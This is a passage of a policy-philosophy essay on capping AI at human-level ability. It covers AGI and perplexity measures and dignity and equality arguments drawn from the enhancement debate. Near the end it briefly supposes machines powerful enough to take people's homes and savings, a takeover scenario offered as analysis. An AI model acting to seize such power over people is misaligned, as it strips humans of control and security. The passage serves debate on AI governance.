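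A defender of the ceiling could add speed to the list of domains. This model's ratio for speed would then be 50, and the strict rule would ban it. But the rule would also ban every existing chatbot, since they all write faster than people, and it still wouldn't limit copying. If the worry is that machines will crowd people out of work or public life, lawmakers would have to limit the total amount of machine work, most likely by limiting the computing power available to AI, and they could do that without defining human level.

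### A score taken from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* is the most careful attempt so far to measure how close AI is to human level. Hendrycks and colleagues started from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over about a century by studying which test results correlate. They took ten broad abilities from it and weighted each at 10%. A system that matches a well-educated adult on all ten scores 100%, which they define as AGI.

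| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, which means they could not keep learning from experience, for instance by remembering a story or a user's correction some time later. Any adult can do this easily. The domain scores show this weakness, which a single overall grade would have hidden. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so its total score is a poor guide to AI's abilities at the end of 2026, but the method still works on newer systems.

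The score is poorly suited to setting a ceiling because it stops at 100%. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in October 2025, so the AI behind the Riemann proof could score no higher. Speed is also capped, at 10%, so a model 50 times faster than a person would get the same mark as one that matched a person's speed. A rule that systems must stay below 100% is the one-gap rule applied to ten domains. It would allow a machine that was superhuman in nine domains and scored 90% only because it could not form memories.

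A lower limit, say 80%, would not solve this, because two systems with the same total can have very different abilities. One might be slightly weak everywhere, while the other might lack two abilities and be outstanding in the rest. In people, a severe deficiency in one ability usually impairs the whole person, so *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores using different kinds of average, some of which lower the total much more for a weak domain than others do. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten results is 57%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten results together and takes the tenth root, would be zero because one of the results is zero.

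*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the test also excludes autonomous agency and leaves unclear whether a system that performs well only when prompted would pass. Aguirre would regard the exclusion of autonomy as a large omission, since it is one of the three properties in his definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. They set out to measure whether a machine has the cognitive abilities of an educated adult, and a ceiling meant to protect people's jobs or their say in government would need a different measure.

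### Perplexity

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which involves no comparison with people. It scores how well a language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it has not seen. Models learn to make these predictions from an enormous quantity of text in the first stage of training, called pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A probability of 50% gives a value of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. The average is called the log-perplexity, and lower is better.

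In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of learning to predict. He wants developers to use perplexity, along with other measurements, to set common limits of the kind Altman and Brockman proposed a week later. He published OpenAI's own figures as a start. The first two columns below come from the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the third converts each value back into a typical probability.

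| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| About 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects | 50% to 51% |

Models that can do groundbreaking mathematics are only seven percentage points better than GPT-4 at predicting the next token in a test set drawn from OpenAI's own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken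 nearly three years at the old rate, but takes about five months at the new one. These results call for some caution because OpenAI says the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Scores are hard to compare between companies, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Scores are also detached from practical tests of what a model can do, so nobody could have predicted from a score of 0.76 that groundbreaking mathematics was coming. Nobody knows how low the score can go, and it doesn't reflect any improvements made after pretraining.

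This last weakness is the most damaging for a ceiling. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and let the model reason at length before it replies, but the score reflects neither. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining results but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls the measure an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining,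 but he too sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as one part of a plan to slow AI down, and a measure that usually moves with capability may be good enough for that purpose.

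No perplexity score corresponds to human-level ability. People are much worse than language models at guessing the next token, so a limit at the human score would ban models that nobody thinks are as capable as a person. Regulators could instead wait until finished models matched people on other tests, note their perplexity, and set the limit there, but that limit would soon be out of date. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity still rose about half as fast as that of the best such models overall. The estimate is uncertain (35% to 75%), and the result may not carry over to the leading companies' models. If it does, a perplexity limit set at human parity would allow superhuman models within a few years unless regulators kept tightening it, and they would need some other measure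 of human level to know how far to go.

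## Dignity: whether more capable machines would diminish human worth

Even with a perfect measure of human-level ability, lawmakers would need a reason to stop machines there. Critics of human enhancement most often objected on grounds of dignity. They thought drugs and genetic engineering would take from people something that gives human life its worth, and some of their arguments also apply to machines.

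### Effort, gifts and Factor X

In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, a 2003 essay in *The New Atlantis*, Leon Kass argues that something would be wrong with enhancement drugs even if they were safe, available to everyone and freely chosen, which would answer the usual objections. When people study, practise or face a fear, they can see how their own actions lead to the improvement. A drug changes them without their doing or understanding anything, and Kass writes that achievements that come about in this impersonal way "are not truly the achievements of persons".

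Kass says that using a calculator does not make him someone who knows arithmetic. Similarly, a mathematician who types in a question and receives a proof has not proved anything. But a pocket calculator is nowhere near human level, so the loss Kass describes depends on who does the work, not on how capable the machine is. He is also less critical of devices that stay outside the body. He allows that people may lose something by using the telephone and the internet, but says they can in principle see what such devices do to them and stop using them. His argument is a good reason to do some things unaided, whether or not machines improve.

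Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, thinks Kass's kind of worry misses the main problem. Nobody believes that a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves more acclaim, so effort cannot be all that people admire. Sandel objects to the drive behind enhancement to remake nature to suit human purposes, which he calls "hyperagency". People with this drive forget that their talents are gifts and largely luck. He expects them to become less humble and to blame one another for more. A coach who now blames a player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. The talented would also share less with the unlucky, because they would think they had earned everything they had.

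Building a mind to order is a clear case of the mastery Sandel objects to, but the consequences he fears don't follow from it. If a machine outdid everybody, human talent would still be as much a matter of luck as before, and talented people might even become humbler. His objection also applies equally to building AI just below human level and building it above that level. Kass noticed a related gap in Sandel's view. Nature's gifts include smallpox and malaria, so people cannot use gratitude for what is given to decide which things to leave alone.

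Francis Fukuyama's argument is more political. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he asked what all people share that entitles them to equal respect, and called it Factor X. He argued that it is reason, language, moral choice, consciousness and other qualities "coming together in a human whole", rather than any one of them, and that every member of the species has the genes that make such a whole possible. He feared that engineers would blur the line between human and non-human. Once people accepted gradations between the two, he thought, they would start to see gradations among humans, and the old hierarchies would return. The podcaster Joseph Walker copied out the central passages in *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama*.

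Fukuyama wrote only a few pages about AI. He suspected that machines would come very close to human intelligence, but he could not see how they would acquire emotions, which he considered at least as important to human dignity as reason. By that standard, a program that outperformed everyone at law and mathematics but felt nothing would lack Factor X, his term for the essential human quality that grounds dignity, and the distinction between humans and machines would remain clear. In a 2025 interview, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he called it an open question whether a machine could ever really feel. He was more worried that people would let machines make life-and-death decisions, which they could do even with a mediocre machine.

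### Bostrom's reply and Macklin's complaint

Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, answers both Kass and Fukuyama. He argues against Kass that some of what nature gives people is harmful, and that they are right to refuse cancer and dementia. Kass had warned that mastery over human nature would lead to something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom points out that the engineers in that novel deliberately stunt most of the population, which is the opposite of enhancement.

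Bostrom's answer to Fukuyama is more useful here. Fukuyama's fear assumes that a society has a fixed amount of moral recognition to give, so newcomers must take theirs from others. But Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people, and Bostrom sees no sign that anyone else lost status as a result. He would extend moral status to whoever needs it, "flesh or silicon".

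Bostrom mentions superintelligent machines only briefly. He would prohibit switching on a supposedly friendly one unless its programmers made a strong case that doing so was safer than the alternative. The laboratory with a proof of safety would meet that condition at once. He does not discuss whether people would lose anything by living alongside such a machine.

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept in a short 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, a volume that the President's Council on Bioethics commissioned, summarises her case. She thinks that people who appeal to dignity at the end of life, for example, usually mean autonomy, the idea that patients should decide about their own treatment, and that in other contexts the word stands for confidentiality or respect for persons. She concluded that medical ethics could drop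 it "without any loss of content".

Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about AI ethics in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*. Writers have appealed to dignity both to defend and to oppose robots that care for the elderly, and the EU's AI Act uses the word six times without defining it. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* defends the concept against Macklin. If respecting dignity meant only respecting autonomy, voluntary slavery and dire poverty would not in themselves violate dignity, but most people think they do.

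That is a fair answer to replacing dignity with autonomy. But Macklin's complaint still puts a burden on anyone who says that AI threatens dignity, because they have to say what exactly it threatens. They could mean any of these:

- *Inherent worth:* the value that every human being has simply for being human.
- *Rank:* the standing of human beings above other beings.
- *Excellence:* the quality people show in what they do, which some have more of than others.

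### Inherent worth

A dignity argument for the ceiling that relied on inherent worth would go like this:

1. Every human being has inherent worth.
2. People have it only as long as nothing else is more capable than they are.
3. Machines above the human level would be more capable.
4. So those machines would take away people's inherent worth, and governments should never allow them.

The second premise is false on almost any view of inherent worth. If worth depended on being the most capable, infants and people with dementia would have none, and neither would most healthy adults, since someone else is better than they are at nearly everything. Rueda and colleagues trace the idea of inherent worth to two main sources, the Christian belief that God made people in his image and Immanuel Kant's belief that people can give moral laws to themselves. More capable machines would not affect whether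 either belief is true.

The Catholic Church has applied the point to AI directly. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, warns against valuing people for the work they can do. It bases their worth on their creation by God, so people who cannot use their abilities, such as the unconscious, keep it in full. The note also plays down AI's computational abilities, describing them as "only a fraction of the broader possibilities of the human mind" (LaPresse, 2025). AI has become a good deal more capable since January 2025, so Catholics would do better to rely on the argument from creation, which would hold even if AI could do everything the human mind can.

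Pope Leo XIV has since devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the rights of industrial workers. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the US bishops' news service, reports a speaker's view that Christianity's most original contribution to the AI debate is the conviction that people "always transcend the sum of their achievements". Someone who believes this has no reason to fear that more capable machines would diminish human worth.

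Some theories of human worth would make it more vulnerable to machines. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, a robot companion comes to think that what makes a person special lies in the love of those around them. On this theory, people who came to love their machines more than their neighbours could reduce their neighbours' worth. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, gives a good reason to reject the theory: it would leave unloved people with no worth.

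A defender of the ceiling could make the weaker claim that very capable machines might lead employers and officials to treat people as if they had no dignity. Rueda and colleagues suggest that people usually mean this kind of treatment when they say something violates human dignity. Machines could well have this effect, and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks they already have (*The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, 2024). At a conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She thinks the danger lies in describing human beings as mere performers of tasks, because once people accept that description, anything that performs the tasks better seems more than human.

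Vallor was writing about the chatbots of early 2024, which were well below human level, so the harm she describes does not depend on machines reaching that level. Her remedy is to stop talking about people that way. A ceiling on AI might make the habit worse, because lawmakers would have to list the tasks that make up human-level ability and write passing scores into law, even though human worth is not supposed to depend on scores. This problem is easy to exaggerate, since citizens could understand the limit as a rough rule, much like a voting age of eighteen, which does not teach anyone that seventeen-year-olds are worthless. But such a law would be an odd way to stop people from measuring one another against machines.

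### Rank

The argument from rank is much closer to what the ceiling's defenders seem to feel:

1. Human beings rank above every other being known to exist.
2. They hold that rank because they reason better.
3. A machine that reasoned better than people would rank above them.
4. Losing first place would be bad enough to justify a permanent ban.

People have long cited their ability to reason as grounds for placing their own dignity above that of other animals, and Tasioulas expects general AI to challenge this view. Fukuyama could avoid the challenge because he values emotions at least as highly as reason, and Vallor could avoid it by appealing to consciousness. Someone who thinks a dog matters less than a child because the dog cannot reason will find the challenge harder to avoid.

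If the first three premises are true, rank explains several features of the ceiling that are otherwise hard to explain. Ability alone would decide who ranks highest, regardless of who owned the machine or how kindly it behaved. People would lose first place only when a machine passed them, so the human level would matter in a way that no other level does. Proving the machine safe would not restore their place. Nor would Bostrom's reply to Fukuyama help, because only one kind of being can rank highest, even if a society can recognise newcomers without making anyone else worse off.

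The fourth premise is the problem. Rueda and colleagues note that dignity originally meant the bearing of an aristocrat. Aristocrats who lost their rank felt the loss, but hardly anyone now thinks it would have justified keeping commoners illiterate. Humanity has also lost status before. Sandel quotes the biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who wrote that Copernicus and Darwin had "demoted man from his bright glory" at the centre of the universe. People adjusted to living on one planet among several and to being related to apes. Most religious believers have never ranked humans first, since they place God, and often angels, above them.

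A believer might answer that ranking below one's creator is not humiliating, but ranking below one's own product is. People may feel that way, though parents are usually proud when their children outdo them. If the machine feels nothing, it outranks people only as a crane does, by being better at a job. If it has feelings and interests, keeping it permanently stunted so that people can stay on top looks much like how aristocrats held others back to protect their own rank.

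A more serious reason to care about rank is that higher beings might claim the right to use lower ones, as people use animals. That fear is about how beings with higher moral status would treat everyone else, so it belongs with the arguments about equality. Without it, the concern about rank is a matter of pride. Pride counts for something, but it is difficult to justify denying a patient a cure to protect human pride.

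### Excellence

Some people do tie their sense of worth to being very good at something, and a few of them have already been overtaken by machines. Their argument for a ceiling would be:

1. Part of a good life is doing something excellently.
2. An achievement stops being excellent, or worth the effort, once a machine can easily do better.
3. Machines above the human level would easily do better at almost everything.
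4. So they would take an important part of the good life away from nearly everyone.

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, at 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated". AlphaGo may not have been his only reason, since he had fallen out with the Korean players' association some years earlier. But his testimony supports the second premise, because he was in a better position than most philosophers to know what it is like to be surpassed by a machine.

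Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. After the programs arrived, players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

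Kass would ask whether the moves were the players' own. Professionals study with the programs and can memorise what they recommend, so part of the improvement may be the programs' rather than theirs. A comparison of years before and after 2016 also cannot rule out every other cause. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people give up or stagnate once they cannot be the best. People also still compete for the human title in chess, where a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

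A limit on general ability would have allowed AlphaGo, which could only play Go. So would Aguirre's ban on combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. To protect Lee, lawmakers would have had to set a separate limit for Go at the level of the best player alive. Ordinary players had nothing to lose from a machine at that level, since other people could already beat them.

Mathematicians have had less time to adjust, and their situation may be worse. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT, reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the survey does not show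 how they reacted to those. The 70% figure is about careers, though, and a person can expect to lose a job in mathematics and still think mathematics is worth doing. Universities and funders could also decide to keep employing mathematicians.

Still, mathematics differs from Go because a theorem can have only one first proof. If a machine finds it, a mathematician who has spent ten years on the problem permanently loses the chance to find it first, whereas two people can enjoy a good game of Go however well computers play. Kass wrote that the best activities, such as loving and learning, need no reward beyond themselves. That applies to learning mathematics and playing Go, but not to discovery or medicine, where part of the point is to give other people something they did not have.

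### Being needed

The second premise is therefore false for games and anything else people do mainly for its own sake. For work that other people need, the argument can be revised to say that people want to be useful as well as skilled, and that nobody will need their work once machines can do it as well and more cheaply. Fukuyama gave limited evidence for this in the interview with Walker. He thinks a universal basic income will never take off because people feel that their dignity comes from work, and being paid merely for existing doesn't make them feel good. He was giving a general impression and cited no survey, and he also doubted that people would run out of useful work. But many people who have lost a job would recognise the feeling that dignity comes from work.

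This version only partly meets the first of the four conditions, that capability itself must be the threat, because price matters as much. A robot surgeon that matched the best human but cost ten times as much would put few surgeons out of work, while a cheap and merely adequate program can replace a call centre's entire staff.

The second condition is harder to meet. People lose the sense of being needed when machines become good enough at their particular occupation, and for many this will happen well before any machine matches humans across all occupations. A translator whose clients have all switched to software gains nothing from a law that keeps the software from matching physicists at physics. Human parity would matter mainly because displaced workers would then have no other kind of mental work to move to. This is the argument's best reason for setting a limit near the human level,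 but copies of a machine slightly below parity could fill most of those jobs too.

The argument for permanence is stronger than it first looks. Danny Hillis told Joy that people would get used to the changes. Kass, though writing about drugs, offers a reply: if people come to regard their altered condition as normal, "we shall have forgotten what we lost". That reply is inadequate alone, because it would let anyone count contentment as evidence of harm. Tasioulas offers a standard that doesn't depend on how people feel. He thinks a good life consists of successfully engaging in worthwhile activities, so a government could not make anyone's life good by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. A contented but useless population could still be badly off by that standard. He leaves open whether art, friendship, play or religion could replace work, and whether the harm is permanent depends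 on the answer.

The argument fails as a case for a ceiling because it does not meet the fourth condition, that no milder measure would do. A society could keep certain work for people without limiting how capable machines become. It could require human judges, as Weizenbaum wanted, or fund mathematicians to understand and explain proofs that machines discover. Tasioulas wants companies to design AI to make human work more skilled and interesting instead of replacing it.

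One objection to reserving jobs for people is that the work would be make-work. A teacher who knows that a better machine teacher exists, and that only the law prevents its use, may not feel very needed. This objection is serious, but it also applies to a ceiling on AI ability. Everyone would know that engineers could build better machines if the law allowed it, so people would still be needed only because of the law. A defender of the ceiling could reply that rules don't spoil an achievement. Marathon runners may not use bicycles, and nobody thinks less of them for it. If that reply works, it works equally well for reserved jobs, which would leave people free to use more capable machines for everything else.

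Dignity is therefore a reason to protect particular kinds of work, and some reason to pace AI development. Most of the young mathematicians in the survey thought their prospects had worsened within a couple of months. That is far too little time for anyone to retrain, or for a university to decide what it still wants mathematicians to do.

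## Equality: whether equal standing needs roughly equal ability

Critics of enhancement warned that a superior class would end political equality, fearing that higher beings might use lower ones as people use animals. Applied to machines, this fear can mean that abler machines would matter more morally than people, would be entitled to run people's lives, or would be too strong to have to treat people fairly. Only the first of these fears depends on machines having moral status.

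### Whether abler beings would count for more

People differ enormously in intelligence, strength and kindness, so their equality has to rest on something else. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls based it on the capacity to have a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice. People have this capacity to different degrees, and Rawls used a circle to explain why the differences don't matter. If the circle has a radius of 1, points 0.1 and 0.9 from the centre are equally inside it. Being inside the circle is a range property, which everything within the range has equally. Rawls thought that anyone with the minimum capacity has a full claim to equal justice, and that a greater capacity adds nothing to the claim.

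Allen Buchanan applied this idea to enhancement in a 2009 article. He treats personhood as a threshold that beings cross when they can reason about what to do and hold one another accountable. Improving someone's reasoning far beyond the threshold would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". On this view, a superintelligent machine could at most be the moral equal of an ordinary adult.

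The philosopher Nicholas Agar replies in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2012) that there could be a second, higher threshold. He compares moral status to a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Differences within the intermediate class don't affect anyone's placement, but a student who improves enough moves up. Agar calls this a weak threshold, because moderate improvements beyond it make no difference but very large ones might. All living people could be in the intermediate class. Rawls's circle also allows for a second threshold, since a point that moves far enough from the centre ends up outside the circle.

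Nobody can say what beings with a higher moral status than persons would be like, and Agar thinks this is to be expected. Anyone who understood the reasoning that earned the higher status could do some of it, and so would already have that status. He therefore argues from experience. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more. If there are three levels within the small range of minds that people know, he thinks there are probably more in the unlimited range above. He calls beings at the next level post-persons.

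Agar's three cases (rocks, sheep and persons) are limited evidence, and they don't form a single scale. Sheep outrank rocks because sheep can feel, and persons outrank sheep because persons can reason about how to act, so each step adds a new kind of capacity. A machine with a thousand times a person's reasoning ability would only have more of a capacity people already have, and Agar has no example of that raising anyone's status.

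Agar's account of the harm is better because it doesn't require anyone to behave badly. He assumes that post-persons would treat ordinary people exactly as they deserve. Most people accept that in a terrible emergency it can be right to sacrifice a few lives to save many, for instance by sending workers into a failing nuclear plant to save a town. They don't accept killing a person for medical research, however useful the results, but researchers kill monkeys to find treatments for people. Agar suspects that humans escape this treatment because nobody has a higher status than they do. If post-persons existed, they might be entitled to experiment on people, who could expect little in return, just as monkeys have helped researchers study Parkinson's disease but no hospital would treat a monkey ahead of a human patient. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that it is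 wrong to risk creating them.

If he is right, people could owe the laboratory's machine sacrifices even with proof that it would harm nobody, because its interests would count for more than theirs.

The argument is open to objection because it makes status depend on mental capacity. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, observes that most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult. Nobody suggests doing the same to a human being whose mental capacities are lower than the chimpanzee's, and he says no one has reconciled the two beliefs. If people have their status because they are human, a cleverer machine can't outrank them. If status depends on mental capacities instead, a machine might outrank people, but some human beings would already rank below others, which is a serious problem for an argument meant to protect equality.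 McMahan also thinks that people kill billions of animals a year for a trivial difference in the pleasure of their meals. If he is right, the way people treat animals is poor evidence of what higher beings may rightly do to lower ones.

Other critics accept that post-persons are possible. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, thinks Buchanan's response to the worry fails, and offers another. Ordinary people might lose some of their immunity to being harmed for the sake of others, but post-persons would have more of it, so the overall distribution of immunity need not get worse. Ingmar Persson asked in the title of a 2013 reply whether Agar was biased against post-persons. The question is reasonable, because Agar says the benefits to post-persons would not make up for the costs to everyone else, but also says morality would permit those costs because post-persons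 matter more. If they do matter more, a world that contains them could be better overall.

Agar can answer that beings who are never created miss nothing. This answer is stronger if people have duties only to those who already exist, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that nobody would then have a moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. That is awkward for Agar, who models his argument on the case against climate change. This strict view would also justify a ban only for the lifetimes of people alive when legislators passed it, because creating post-persons would change so much that different children would be born afterwards. The people living beside post-persons in 2500 would owe their existence to the decision to create them, so on the strict view it would not have harmed them. A looser view, which gives existing people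 extra weight, avoids both problems, but then large enough benefits to new beings could outweigh the harm.

Agar's threshold is also too high to justify a ceiling at human parity. He holds that differences across the whole human range don't affect status, so a machine slightly better than the best human would still be in the same intermediate class as humans. A cautious legislator could reply that nobody knows where the next class begins, and that the human range is the only one known to be safe. This is a sensible reason to stop near the top of the human range, but only if machines can have moral status at all.

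### Equal claims in very large numbers

Machines could have stronger claims on resources than people without having a higher moral status. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a super-patient, and one that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a super-beneficiary. The second idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" that gained more from every sacrifice than other people lost. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, would seem to have to sacrifice everyone to it.

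Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. Designers could leave out the boredom and habituation that soon dull human pleasures. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people and cost far less to keep alive. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then sustain 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life.

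Even people who reject utilitarianism face this problem, because ordinary political principles lead to similar results. Suppose a country of 50 million people spends $1 trillion a year on a universal basic income, or $20,000 per person. Then 950 million digital minds arrive with an equal claim. Everyone now gets $1,000, which might keep a digital mind running but would not feed a person. If each mind also has a vote, the newcomers make up 95% of the electorate and can set the budget.

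*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate an individual who benefits more than any human could with a group that outweighs humans because it is large. Limiting AI to human-level ability would not rule out either. The group's members could all be of average intelligence or well below it, and an individual machine could be unintelligent but extraordinarily happy.

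Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying instead. The creator of a digital mind might have to post a bond to cover its needs, or share a single vote with all the copies. They argue that people would accept such rules for themselves if humans could have a baby every few minutes. They also favour a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. This would produce almost as much total well-being as giving digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth that even 0.01% of it would make humans very rich.

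If machines have no moral status, an easier solution is not to give them votes or incomes. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, notes that the law already treats companies, some Indian temples and a New Zealand river as persons. Legislators can grant legal personality because it is useful, whether or not a river has interests. They can also refuse it, and one of Chesterman's options is a law that reserves it for human beings and their institutions. If machines do have moral status, such a law might wrong them badly. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would amount to a doctrine of racial supremacy.

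### Whether the more intelligent could take charge

Most countries restrict the liberty of some adults with severe intellectual disabilities. A court may stop them from signing contracts, managing their own money or living where they like, and most people think this can be justified if it is for their own good. In a 2009 essay, the philosopher Daniel Wikler imagined that enhancement had produced a large population as far above ordinary adults intellectually as ordinary adults are above the people now under such restrictions. He asked whether the enhanced could justly restrict everyone else in the same way.

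Whether equal standing needs roughly equal ability depends on how a society measures competence. If the standard is relative, people are competent when they reason about as well as most others, so ordinary adults would count as incompetent once most of the population was much cleverer. Under a fixed standard, people only need to manage daily life well enough, and nobody loses the right to run their own life because a neighbour could run it better. The fixed standard explains why professors may not take charge of their less educated neighbours' savings, and it seems to protect ordinary people completely.

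Wikler noticed that the standard for competence depends on the tasks people face. People of average ability can handle a lease or a tax return because people of roughly average ability designed them. A population made much cleverer by enhancement would design institutions to suit itself, and ordinary adults might then be unable to cope. Wikler tentatively concluded that enhanced people might in some circumstances have a duty to restrict ordinary people's liberty for their own good.

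In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) suggests that superenhanced beings might have the right to introduce political arrangements too sophisticated for ordinary people to take part in, much as adults run democracies that children can't join. He counts this as a harm, but thinks legislators would have to weigh it against benefits such as lower prices and faster science.

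The political philosopher David Estlund considers a right against asymmetrical subjection, meaning one-sided subjection to laws that others make. He says people commonly believe they have this right even if some know better than others what the law should be, but he allows exceptions for a "competence gap", as with children. *Epistocratic Paternalism*, which compares rule by the wise with paternalism, refines this exception by arguing that knowing better does not by itself justify taking charge, but may do so if the other person's competence is also low and the improvement would be large. A more capable AI could offer a large improvement, but it would not make people less competent unless it also made the world harder to manage.

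Machines could do that without having moral status or any wish to rule. Suppose banks and employers used AI to write contracts of 4,000 pages and revise them every day. No adult could follow such a contract alone, and a court might reasonably doubt that anyone who signed one understood it. But AI could also explain the contract. Many people with intellectual disabilities now keep control of their affairs because someone they trust helps them understand their choices. An honest machine adviser could do the same for everyone else, though much would depend on whether it worked for them or for the bank.

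People also have a stronger claim to simple institutions against machines than against Wikler's enhanced majority. The enhanced could fairly object to living in a society designed for people slower than themselves, but keeping contracts short isn't unfair to a machine without moral status. A legislature could therefore require contracts, ballots and benefit forms to be simple enough for an ordinary adult to understand, which would sacrifice some efficiency but do machines no injustice. It would need the same rule for programs far below human parity, since they could still write contracts that are too hard to understand.

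A cruder risk is that people will lose their say merely because others believe that someone else deserves it more. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* warns that political equality would be hard to defend if anyone could reliably identify some people as more moral by nature, and that even a bogus science of moral improvement could help authoritarians. A government could similarly use a test on which its AI made better moral judgments than voters did to justify taking away their say. Voters might reject the AI even if the test were sound, but their reason would then be self-determination, however competent they thought they were.

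### What holds the strong to justice

On Thomas Hobbes's account, the strong accept equality because they can't be safe without it. In *Leviathan* (1651) he wrote that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting in secret or by joining with others. He added that even if nature had made people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms.

In 1751 David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never make people "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought people should treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not apply to them and they could own no property. He said humans stood in this relation to animals. He also wrote that Europeans had been tempted to see the native peoples of the Americas in the same way, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and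 even of humanity in their treatment of them.

If machines were far stronger than people, people would be in the position of Hume's creatures. The machines might treat them well, but people would keep their homes and savings only as long as the machines allowed it. The argument assumes that the machines have goals of their own and enough power to pursue them, but not that they have moral status.

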